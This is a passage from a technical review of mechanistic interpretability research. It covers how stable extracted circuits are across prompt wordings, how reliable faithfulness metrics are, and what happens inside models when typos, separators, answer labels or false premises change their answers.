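The table still shows a small advantage for a circuit's own band, between 1.6 and 2.9 points, which is statistically significant in every model. The researchers attribute it to the ablation method, because it disappeared when they set the removed activations to zero. This argument is weak because zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near chance, which left almost no room for an advantage to appear. When they replaced the activations with averages instead, the advantage was no longer significant, but the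 estimates in those three models were larger than before, about 5 to 7 points. There may therefore still be a small real difference between the bands.

They also took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt, inserted it into a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model now output the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and this rate differed by at most 0.4 points when both prompts came from the same band. However, the swap worked best very late, at layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the stream probably already contains the answer. The result shows that the model represents its answer in the same form for rare and common words, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model found the answer.

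### Would these tests notice two mechanisms?

A test that never finds separate mechanisms would be useless, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built models that have them. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a word in the prompt and copy the word that followed it. After the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the answer in a table it memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different answers.

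Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers did the reverse. So the researchers knew, before looking for circuits, that these six models used different components for the two rules.

The tests gave the right result in all six cases. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.211. A circuit for one rule scored only 57.7% on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. The edges specific to one rule did not contribute to performance on the other.

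These two mechanisms were very different, since one depended on attention and the other on MLPs. The experiment doesn't show that the tests would detect a subtler difference, such as the one Franco and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, where the same name-mover head receives different signals depending on the order of the names. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once. If a model used the same connection at different positions for rare and common words, the circuits would look the same.

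The transfer test also had limited statistical power. It had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. It could easily have missed a separate mechanism that matters for one answer in a hundred.

The main result also held for circuits found with EAP-IG, which did about equally well on all bands even though EAP-IG chose quite different edges from ACDC (the overlap between their circuits was 0.28 to 0.60). In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement with the same five models, edges specific to one band were 94 to 99% as helpful on the other bands as on their own. Only Pythia-410M had a significant own-band advantage (1.9 points). The researchers did not repeat the activation swaps on this task.

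### How a loose test hides the problem

Whether researchers notice these differences depends on how strictly they test a circuit. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from head 5.5 to head 7.9. A strict test gives head 5.5's clean output to head 7.9 and its corrupted output to every other component that receives it. A looser test, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation, gives the clean output to all later components because head 5.5 has at least one connection in the circuit.

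They applied both tests to the edges common to all five conditions. Accuracy was higher under the looser test, by 22 points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B, where it went from about 12% to about 97%. A researcher using only the looser test would have concluded that this small core performs the whole task, when most of the performance came from connections outside it. The problem was worst in the largest model. Many published circuits consist of whole heads, with all their outgoing connections intact.

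### Why many circuits fit one behaviour

If a model has several routes to the same answer, a search that removes every unnecessary part will drop some of them, and small differences in the prompts can determine which ones it keeps. In an invented example, ACDC deletes any route whose removal changes the predictions by less than 0.010, and routes A and B can each produce the answer alone. On prompts with common words, removing A changes the predictions by 0.009, so ACDC deletes A and must then keep B. On prompts with rare words, removing A changes them by 0.011, so ACDC keeps A and can then delete B. The two circuits contain different routes, although the model uses both routes on both sets of prompts.

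The edges found in only one band seem to be borderline cases of this kind. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked all edges with EAP-IG, 59 to 84% of the band-specific edges, depending on the model, fell below the cut-off for a circuit of the same size. Only 1 to 2% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three samples from their band.

Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads in GPT-2 small that took over when the name mover heads were removed. Such backups complicate any search that removes components one at a time, because the effect of each removal depends on which components remain. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits vary between runs and that different circuits can do the same job, but they don't claim that the intact models contain several complete routes. Showing that would take further experiments that ablate several circuits together.

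In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every subset of the network on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logical operation to every neuron. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same outputs through different intermediate steps. They counted an interpretation as valid if each neuron's activations were consistent with its assigned operation and its inputs. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 536 each.

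Starting from the algorithm didn't settle which mechanism the network used. The researchers picked two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing the activations had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000.

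XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise) and a one-digit answer, so an explanation has few outputs to match. A language model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary are much harder to reproduce by accident. Training a network on several logical operations at once also reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations, and language models have to do far more than four things. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had many explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who thinks large models don't have this problem has to show why.

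They also ask whether it matters that a network can have more than one explanation. If the aim is to predict or control a model, any explanation that helps do so may be good enough. It matters more if the aim is to learn why a model gave a particular answer. Two readings of the XOR network describe different intermediate steps, so someone who wants to know what the network did can't accept both.

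### How much of the difference is noise?

Even if a model had only one mechanism, circuits extracted from a limited number of prompts would vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced this variation to its sources. They first measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small for each prompt. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the average effect. When they used EAP's estimates instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

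They then drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and ran EAP-IG on each. Across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, the average overlap between the resulting circuits was only 0.561. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, it was 0.799, so rewording seemed to change the circuits less than redrawing the same prompts did. The two averages aren't fully comparable, because the paraphrases didn't cover subject-verb agreement. But they show that an overlap of 0.6 between two wordings, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between two samples of the same wording.

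The method's settings also affected which circuits it found. For the name task in the instruction-tuned Llama, the circuits from two versions of the method had an overlap of only 0.071. However, these circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the differences between them may not be evidence about the model's mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from the non-uniqueness in the XOR networks. More prompts or better estimates could reduce the instability, but even unlimited data would still leave several explanations that all fit perfectly.

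Better scoring removes some of the noise. EAP-IG weights every step between the corrupted and the clean prompt equally, whereas the conductance method of Wu and colleagues weights each step by how much the activation changes in it. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the output is the sum of two branches. In branch A, the activation rises evenly from 0 to 1 and the slope of the output with respect to it is always 0.5, so A adds 0.5 to the output. In branch B, the activation rises from 0 to 1 entirely within the first of five steps. The slope is 1 in that step and 0 in the other four, so B adds 1. EAP-IG averages the five slopes and gives B a score of 0.2, below A's 0.5. Conductance counts only the step in which B's activation changes, so it gives B the correct score of 1.

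Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks branches correctly when the output is the sum of the branches, and that integrated gradients can get the order wrong. Real models also feed one component's output into another, which the theorem doesn't cover. Wu and colleagues also compared circuits from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. Across samples, circuits found with conductance overlapped at least about as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more, with similar faithfulness. But the differences between sentence patterns remained. Some of the variation that earlier studies attributed to wording was probably noise, though the difference between the two groups of agreement sentences in GPT-2 small was not.

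### What a faithfulness score measures

A transfer test depends on a faithfulness score, and the score has problems of its own. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into it:

- how finely to divide the model (heads, neurons or features)
- whether to ablate components, single connections or whole paths
- what to put in place of the original activation
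- at which token positions to do so
- whether to remove information from a clean run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same methodological choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating heads. These choices affect what a circuit has to do. If researchers replace activations with averages over many sentences like the Mary prompt, the averages still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. If they use zeros instead, the circuit may also have to work out that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researchers' method as well as the circuit.

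The worse of two circuits can also get the better score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a fourth method on four tasks, including the name task. They called a circuit better if it matched the full model's answer on more prompts from a separate set. On the greater-than task, any valid year counted. With the usual score, based on KL divergence, the worse circuit scored better in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

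They think this happens because ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the altered inputs. Restoring some of the model's original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 cases that were selected because the ranking was persistently wrong. That supports their explanation for those cases, but it isn't a success rate for circuits in general.

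Geng and colleagues also used ablation to measure the circuits' answers, so "worse" needs some care. They compared a score for the whole probability distribution (KL) with a score for the top answer, and two reasonable scores will sometimes disagree. In a second experiment, they made rival circuits by swapping parts of published ones. When the replacement activations came from other prompts and the two scores disagreed, the circuit with the better KL score was worse by only 1 to 4 points on average. KL was much less reliable when the replacements were zeros. On the greater-than task, the circuit with the better KL score was the wrong one in 53.4% of pairs, and the average loss was 25.5 points. This is another reason to distrust the zero-ablation check that Bayat Makou and colleagues used to explain away the small own-band advantage.

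Some extreme scores on individual prompts are harmless. Faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the model's, so it becomes erratic when the model's effect is close to zero. If the model's effect is 4.0 and the circuit's is 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. If they are 0.1 and 0.5, the circuit is off by the same 0.4, but faithfulness is 5. Wu and colleagues find that the worst scores tend to occur where the model's effect is small, and they consider this variation mostly benign. Their explanation doesn't cover the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in the name circuit using KL divergence, which involves no such division. In some of those cases, the circuit predicted the wrong name with high confidence.

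The way researchers compare circuits can also mislead them, because high overlap can be just as spurious as low overlap. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained 416-million-parameter transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a model in which training had set 75% of the weights to zero. The lists of the ten top-scoring attention heads in each overlapped heavily, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them made the list. When the researchers broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. Overlap between groups of connections was low from the start, in some cases close to chance.

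### Ways to get a more reliable circuit

The simplest safeguard is to extract a circuit several times from fresh samples and keep the edges that most runs select. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. Their 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, so repeated extraction is practical for small models but soon requires a lot of compute for larger ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively propose an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. None of the Pythia circuits in the table would meet that standard, yet they transfer well, so a circuit with unstable edges can still be a good guide to the behaviour.

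Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn the vote into a guarantee. Their method deletes each prompt from the dataset with probability *p*, runs an ordinary circuit-finding method on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. An edge enters the circuit if the share of runs that select it is reliably above a threshold τ. It is certified as outside the circuit if the share that reject it is above τ. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the edge out. With 99.9% confidence, each certified decision would stay the same after any *r* additions, deletions or replacements of prompts, where

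*r* = log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*, rounded down.

With τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, the settings they used for image classifiers, the formula gives *r* = 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Deleting 99% of the examples each time would raise *r* to 59, but the method would then have to find a circuit from very little data.

Anani and colleagues tested only one language model, GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the underlying method. The certified circuits matched EAP-IG's best accuracy with 58% fewer edges on the name task, 38% fewer on a harder version of it and 75% fewer on the greater-than task. On prompts of a different kind from those in the dataset, accuracy on the harder name task rose from 85% to 91%. They chose the settings separately for each task and reported the best ones, which probably inflates these results somewhat.

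The guarantee doesn't cover rewording every prompt in a dataset of several hundred, because that means several hundred replacements, far more than *r* allows. A certified circuit could also be a stable mixture of two mechanisms if the dataset always contains prompts that trigger each one. Voting can also remove redundant routes. If half the runs keep route A and the other half keep route B, neither reaches 95%, and the circuit loses both. This may explain why the strict core in Pythia-1.4B had only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy until the researchers relaxed the rule to three conditions out of five.

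Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare activations rather than edges to decide whether two models share a mechanism. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. They then check whether a variant's activations resemble those of the model it came from more than those of the other model. The models score near 1 if this comparison can't distinguish them and near 0 if it always can.

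The test separated six algorithms well in transformers that the researchers had programmed by hand to run them. On the name task, which compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, the average score was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found a different circuit in each family. But models in a family also share their training data, which could make their activations similar whatever the mechanism. The test would be more useful here if someone adapted it to compare two wordings in a single model, where training data can't explain a difference.

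### Word frequency is not sentence structure

The copying experiments are compatible with the failures of transfer between versions of a task, because they changed how common the words were, not where the relevant information was in the prompt. When a rare word replaces a common one, the model still has to find and copy the same position. Moving the subject next to the verb, or asking about the eighth object in a list instead of the first, changes where the information is and may change which operations the model needs. Models could plausibly have one mechanism for all word frequencies and several for different kinds of sentence.

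One of the copying experiments changed slightly more than word choice. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten unrelated words from the prompt, the Pythia-160M circuits for the short and long versions had an overlap of only 0.539, but each kept an average of 96.7% of its accuracy when tested on the other version. Removing a comma also shortens the prompt without changing the task, so this result is mildly encouraging for that case, though a comma in a real sentence can affect how the model parses it.

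The copying results also affect how to read the transfer tests by Rai and colleagues. Low overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, since two runs on the same kind of prompt can overlap by less than 0.4. Failed transfer is better evidence, but one-way failure can happen without separate mechanisms. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from common words lost accuracy on rare words, apparently because those circuits were smaller and lacked some generally useful edges. Rai and colleagues would probably have counted that as one-way transfer, their most common result. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are harder to explain this way, because only one circuit in a pair can be the smaller one.

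Successful transfer doesn't prove the mechanism is the same, either. A circuit of heads and MLP layers can carry over from one wording to another while the signals inside those heads change, as Franco and colleagues found for name order. To rule out such a change, researchers have to compare what the heads read and write, which edge overlap and transfer tests don't measure.

A reasonable test for the Mary prompt would first find several circuits for each wording, with and without the comma, to see how much circuits vary when the wording stays the same. It would then take the edges that most circuits share and add those found only with the comma. If the added edges help equally on both wordings, the circuits probably differ only by an accident of the search. If they help only on prompts with a comma, much as the rule-specific edges in the two-rule transformers helped only with their own rule,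 GPT-2 small probably uses a different mechanism when the comma is there.

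## What happens inside a model when an irrelevant detail changes its answer?

To explain prompt sensitivity, researchers have to find what differs inside a model when one wording leads to the right answer and another to a wrong one. Some explanations rest on correlations, such as a signal that is weaker on prompts the model answers wrongly. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing the signal and checking whether the answer changes.

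### The distance between two prompts

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a general mathematical account. Suppose that two prompts with the same meaning produce activations *h₀* and *h₁* at some layer, and that *y* is the correct next token. If the difference Δ*h* = *h₁* − *h₀* is small, then

log p(*y* | *h₁*) − log p(*y* | *h₀*) ≈ *g* · Δ*h*,

where *g* is the gradient of the log-probability at *h₀*. A product of this kind can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so, approximately,

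|log p(*y* | *h₁*) − log p(*y* | *h₀*)| ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖.

If the bound were close to zero, the model would have to give the correct answer about the same probability under both prompts. Liu and Chu calculated the bound for 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance ‖Δ*h*‖ grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. In an image classifier, by contrast, the representations of pictures of the same class moved closer together over most of the layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models spread apart the representations of prompts that mean the same thing.

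This comparison is shaky. They scaled the image activations to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, and a distance of 70 can't come from vectors scaled that way. Activations in the residual stream tend to get longer from layer to layer, which would increase the distance between two prompts' activations even if the angle stayed the same. A high bound also allows a large change without guaranteeing one. With *g* = (0.5, 0) and Δ*h* = (0, 4), the bound is 0.5 × 4 = 2, but the log-probability doesn't change because the two vectors are perpendicular.

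Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also changed their answers more between templates, but this evidence is correlational. To test for a causal effect, Liu and Chu replaced one prompt's activations at a single layer with the other prompt's. In Qwen1.5-4B, the right answer's log-probability originally differed between templates by an average of 2.49 on a set of science questions, so one template made the right answer about 12 times as probable as the other. Replacing activations a quarter of the way through the model reduced the gap to 1.66. The gap fell to 1.06 when they did this at the halfway point and to 0.73 at three quarters, where one template made the right answer about twice as probable as the other.

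Almost any theory would predict this result, because later overwriting leaves less of the model in which the two runs can diverge. The result shows that the activations carry the effect of the wording, but not that the distance between them is what matters. A better test would compare reducing that distance along the gradient with reducing it by the same amount in other directions.

### Typos and attention

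In most of Liu and Chu's comparisons, typos changed the activations more than paraphrases did. One reason is how models split text into tokens. A familiar word like "explains" may be a single token, but "expkains" breaks into several unfamiliar pieces. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, report that these pieces receive a disproportionate share of the model's attention, an effect they call attention diversion.

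Researchers added typos to 10% of the words in prompts, either replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent letters. On grade-school maths problems, the replacements cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 84.5% to 70.6%, and the swaps cut it to 56.9%. Adding fillers such as "um" only lowered it to 84.0%, so longer prompts alone don't explain the loss.

Attention diversion was greater on examples where the model's answer changed from right to wrong, but this is only a correlation. To separate the effect of diverted attention from that of the broken words themselves, Zhu and colleagues restored the clean prompt's attention pattern, its token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the input), or both. The table gives the share of lost accuracy that each change recovered on 100 maths problems. Negative numbers mean that accuracy fell further.

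| Restored | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Embeddings only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

The typos had lowered Llama's accuracy by 34 points. Restoring its attention lowered it by another 14 points, while restoring both recovered 24. This is causal evidence that diverted attention isn't the whole problem. Attention that goes to the right place still copies the wrong content if a typo has broken the word there. The intervention probably does some damage itself, since restoring both should otherwise recover nearly all the lost accuracy. Qwen's percentages are especially uncertain because it had lost only 14 points.

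The evidence that broken-up words cause the loss of accuracy is mixed. In a separate test on 500 maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.2% with wrong-key typos, 66.2% with neutral padding of the same length, and 68.2% with letter swaps, which broke up words just as much as the wrong keys. In Llama-3.3-70B, errors like those text-scanning software makes broke up more words than either kind of typo but hardly affected accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these errors leave word pieces the model has seen before.

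The effect also depended on which words the typos hit. When letter swaps affected a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when no number was affected. But swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the problem, and a model that solves the new problem correctly gets marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues note that a corrupted number is still a valid number and that nobody can recover the original from the altered text. So part of the loss in maths isn't sensitivity to an irrelevant detail. The 33% figure and the losses on reading comprehension and common-sense questions are better evidence of that sensitivity.

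### The character between two examples

Prompts often include a few worked examples before the actual question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 characters as the separator between these examples and changed nothing else. The gap in MMLU accuracy between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. On a set of science questions, however, Qwen's gap was only 1.8 points.

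The paper's only internal analysis used a task in which Llama-3.1-8B has to look up a key in a list and return its value. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The correct key's score, relative to the other keys, was 25% higher with a line break than with a space. The paper concludes that a good separator steers the model's attention towards the relevant part of the prompt.

These "attention scores" come from feature ablation, an input attribution method that deletes parts of the input. They therefore measure how much the answer depends on the key, but not which heads attend to it. A model has to depend on the key to give the right value, however the separator helped. The result is correlational and provides little evidence about the mechanism.

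Su and colleagues also found that Qwen's average MMLU accuracy across separators rose from 49.7% to 63.9% when the prompt stated which character separated the examples. The model may have trouble telling where one example ends and the next begins, but they did not look for this confusion inside the model.

### When the signal for the task is too weak

A more specific explanation concerns how a model represents its task. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared instructions such as "The capital city of Japan is" with examples such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They used the logit lens to turn the output of each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into words. For some heads, these words named the task. Head 16.25 produced words like "cities" for both kinds of prompt about capitals, and "companies"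 for prompts about who makes a product.

Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. When the model failed, fewer of these heads were active and their outputs were weaker. For example, a prompt asking which company produces the Bluesmobile sometimes made a model name the film *The Blues Brothers* instead of Dodge. The researchers think the signal for the task was too weak in such cases to override the more familiar association.

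To test this, they took prompts on which the model had failed and replaced these heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers. Since the model had failed on all of these prompts, accuracy could only go up, and a random disturbance might also have fixed a few. But in a similar experiment with prompts that named no task (just "Japan:"), outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have the same effect as outputs from the correct task. The effect therefore depends on the content of the heads' outputs as well as their strength.

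This is the best causal evidence so far for a general account of prompt sensitivity, but its strength varies by task, with the heads accounting for between 10% and 90% of performance. If the account is right, comparing two circuits by their edges could miss the cause of a failure, because the same heads can be in both circuits but weaker in one.

### Finding the right option and writing its letter

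To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must find the right option and then write its label. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied the second step in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They identified 45 attention heads and MLP layers that directly affect the output. Replacing the outputs of all 45 with their outputs on a question with a different correct letter was enough to make the model favour that letter most of the time.

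Attention heads called correct letter heads attend from the last token to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output. Earlier heads, called content gatherers, attend to the text of the right option and pass on the information that the correct letter heads use to select the letter.

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the correct letter heads look for something like "the third item in the list", which would work with any labels. They built a three-dimensional approximation of what the heads compare, based on questions labelled A to D, and patched in the resulting attention. On ordinary questions it worked as well as the full version. They then changed the prompts:

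- Replacing line breaks with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did removing the introductory sentence.
- With random letters such as O, E, B and P, the approximation recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
- With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads seemed not to contribute.

The explanation therefore held when the formatting changed but held only partly when the labels changed. The heads apparently use both an item's position and the particular letter that labels it.

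Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, studied how newer models handle unusual answer labels. In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, they swapped activations at the last token between versions of a question with the right option in different places. Swapping them at layer 24 changed the model's answer, mainly because of a single attention head. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, the logit lens showed that the model at first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. It switched abruptly to Q, Z, R and X at layer 29, and swapping activations also had a decisive effect only from that layer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B switched similarly at layer 23.

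They suggest that this late switch could explain why some models perform poorly with unusual labels. The patching is causal evidence about how the models reach correct answers. But they analysed only questions that the models answered correctly, so their explanation of the failures is still a hypothesis.

The choice of option seems to happen earlier still. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes (simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations) on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then shuffled the letters without moving the options or retraining the probes. At the line break after the last option, the probes still identified the right option's position but no longer its letter. Just before the answer, in the late layers, they identified its letter but no longer its position.

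This suggests that the models choose an answer as soon as they have read all the options, and find its letter later. A probe shows only that the information is present, but Wong and colleagues report that patching activations along the probes' directions supports the same two-step account. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes heads that fit the earlier step. It calls them decision heads, and they attend mainly to the text of the options, much like Chinchilla's content gatherers.

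The order of the prompt can interfere with the choice itself. Attention heads only copy from earlier tokens, so if a passage comes after the question and the options, the model processes the options before it has seen the passage. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) identifies this as the reason models do worse with that order. It tests the explanation causally, by blocking attention from the options to the passage and by patching in option activations computed with the passage available. The architecture causes this kind of order effect, so it can occur without any particular head malfunctioning.

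Other failures may happen after the model has found the answer. In *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024), the match between queries and keys in certain attention heads often identified the right option more reliably than the model's final output did. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) finds that when Qwen2.5-VL answers questions about images, how clearly its label-copying heads favour one label depends on which set of labels the prompt uses, though this evidence is correlational. A model that gives the wrong letter may still have picked the right option, so someone comparing the circuits for a right and a wrong answer should first find out which step failed.

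### Recalling a fact or copying a false statement

Given the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", a model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". In 2024, Ortu and colleagues traced this choice to a few attention heads in the later layers. In GPT-2 small, the heads that most favour "Apple" are 10.7 and 11.10, which Wang and colleagues had called negative name movers in the circuit for the Mary prompt. They work by lowering the logit of "Google". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by five, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to about 50%.

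*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) are replications from the University of Amsterdam that changed the prompts. Both reproduced the main results on the original prompts, but some of the claims about the heads did not hold.

| Claim about the heads | Result of the replications |
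|---|---|
| A few late heads largely decide between recalling and copying | Held in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, but specialisation was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B |
| The heads push in the same direction whatever the premise word | Held in GPT-2 small, though their strength varied |
| Strengthening the heads that favour the fact gives more factual answers | Held for new sentence structures, but the effect depended heavily on the subject matter |
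| These heads specifically suppress false statements | Failed, because they suppress true statements too |

The premise word made little difference by itself. Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the factual answer in 1.9% of cases with "Review" and 6.4% with "Assess". After they strengthened the two attention heads, the rate varied more, from 31% to 50% depending on the word.

Sentence structure mattered more. In the original prompts, the second sentence is identical to the first up to the missing answer, and GPT-2 small recalled the fact in 4% of cases. Campregher and colleagues rewrote the first sentence as "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google" and left the second unchanged. The model then recalled the fact in 22% of cases without any change to the heads, and in 77% when they multiplied the heads' attention by five.

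Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 small then gave the factual answer 49.8% of the time, about as often as it had with the original prompts when the heads were strengthened. The two sets of prompts weren't identical, but that probably doesn't explain so large a difference. The logit of the false word also fell, by about 20% in GPT-2 small and by less than 10% in the two larger models. The question format evidently makes the models less likely to copy the false word, although measuring the logits doesn't show which components respond to the format.

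Strengthening the heads as well raised factual answers to 94% of those that gave either the fact or the false word. Across all 4,329 prompts, copied answers fell by 1,996 but factual answers rose by only 593, so answers that were neither rose by 1,403. The heads mostly stop the model from copying, and whether it then gives the fact depends on the rest of the model.

Campregher and colleagues tested this more directly by putting the true statement in the prompt, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple". If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should not make factual answers less frequent. But GPT-2 small's factual answers fell below 90% when they multiplied the heads' attention by five and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia-6.9B showed the same decline. This is good causal evidence that the heads suppress copying in general, which also fits their role in the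 Mary prompt.

Another problem with the original data is that the subject contains the answer in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, as in "Honda Aviator". When the heads' attention was multiplied by ten, GPT-2 small gave the factual answer on 71% of these prompts but on 23% of the others. Much of what looked like factual recall may therefore have been copying from the subject. This overlap also casts doubt on Ortu and colleagues' claim that the model stores the fact at the position of the subject. Dotsinski and colleagues did not find that pattern in Pythia-6.9B, or in GPT-2 small for prompts about arts and entertainment, where the subject rarely contains the answer.

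The heads that matter also depend on the topic, especially in larger models. Head 24.5 in Pythia-6.9B promotes copying when the answer is a location and recall when it is a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset is close to zero (0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78), so a search that averages over prompts would miss it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened the two heads that most promoted the factual answer and, separately, switched off the head that most promoted copying. Neither change had much effect, raising the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The heads that determine which answer the model gives may be more spread out in Llama, or the logit lens may have failed to find them.

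## When does an internal signal track the prompt's format instead of the concept?

A signal inside a model may not cause the model's failures, even if it is strong when the model fails and weak when it succeeds. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found such a signal in GPT-2 small, with a name that made it a plausible cause, but the explanation did not hold up under their own controls. Researchers can make similar mistakes with probes, steering vectors and the labels they give to neurons.

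### The "keys" audit

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated 300 prompts like the Mary prompt from 29 first names, eight places, eight objects and four sentence patterns. GPT-2 small completed 79.7% of them with the right name. They ran each prompt's layer 8 residual stream through a public sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features, then looked for features whose activations differed between failed and successful prompts.

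The largest difference was in feature 17,491, which had an average activation of 10.28 on the failed prompts and 0.18 on the others. Its automatic label was about encryption and security keys. One of the eight objects was "the keys", and most of the failures involved it.

| Object | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the keys" | 45 | 42 | 93.3% |
| The other seven | 255 | 19 | 7.5% |

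One possible explanation for this is that the word "keys" activates a representation of cryptography that interferes with finding the name. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this explanation with three controls.

They first subtracted the feature's contribution from the residual stream at every token of the 45 prompts. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. This rules out the simplest explanation, that this one feature at layer 8 stops the model from answering. The feature could still contribute to the failures. Nine other features differed almost as much between failed and successful prompts, and if they all carry the effect of the word, removing one leaves the rest in place. The damage could also happen before layer 8.

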